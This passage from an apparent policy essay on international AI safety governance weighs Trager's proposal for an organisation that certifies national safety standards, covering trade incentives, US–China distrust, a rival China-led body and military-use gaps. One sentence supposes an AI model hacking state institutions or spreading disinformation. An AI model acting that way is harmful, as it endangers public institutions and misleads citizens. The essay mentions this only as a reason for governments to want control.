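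Trager expects Beijing and Washington to join, especially if their trading partners do. The decision depends on how many of those partners would restrict trade with a country that stays out. Suppose a government gains 100 a year by letting its developers ignore the standard, and loses 20 for each large trading partner that restricts trade in response. It stays out if four partners do this and joins if six do. The first few members therefore bear the cost of restricting trade before the restrictions have much effect, and each would prefer to join later.

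Distrust may keep the United States and China from joining even if they would benefit overall. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *The Framework Transfers, the Leverage Doesn’t* asks whether Washington would accept a freeze if it could not confirm that Beijing was honouring it, or whether Beijing would pause while American companies were ahead. Distrust is less of a problem for Trager's plan than for a pause, because safety standards let both countries continue to build. Lee adds that China has its own reasons to control AI, since a model that hacked state institutions or spread disinformation would threaten social stability.

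Rival organisations are another obstacle. The Washington Examiner's *China built an AI empire for the global south* (2026) reports that 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026 to found the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, with its headquarters in China and without the United States. President Trump has rejected all international control of AI. If China backed one body and the United States another, each body could certify its backer's allies, and a country that failed one body's standards could join the other body.

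The plan also seems unlikely to cover the hardest cases, because it works through the rules that governments impose on companies. Certifying that a country supervises its developers would not reveal whether its army uses their models to choose targets, unless members agreed to include military use in the standards. The UN weapons talks suggest that several would refuse.

Trager thinks governments could set up the organisation within months. The founding of FATF suggests he could be right, but FATF did not publish its first blacklist until 2000, 11 years after it was founded. A smaller group could start sooner with tests and incident reports. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to require testing before release and independent audits for access to their combined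 markets. LaForge and Orr suggest that these countries agree on red lines in time for the AI summit in Geneva in June 2027.
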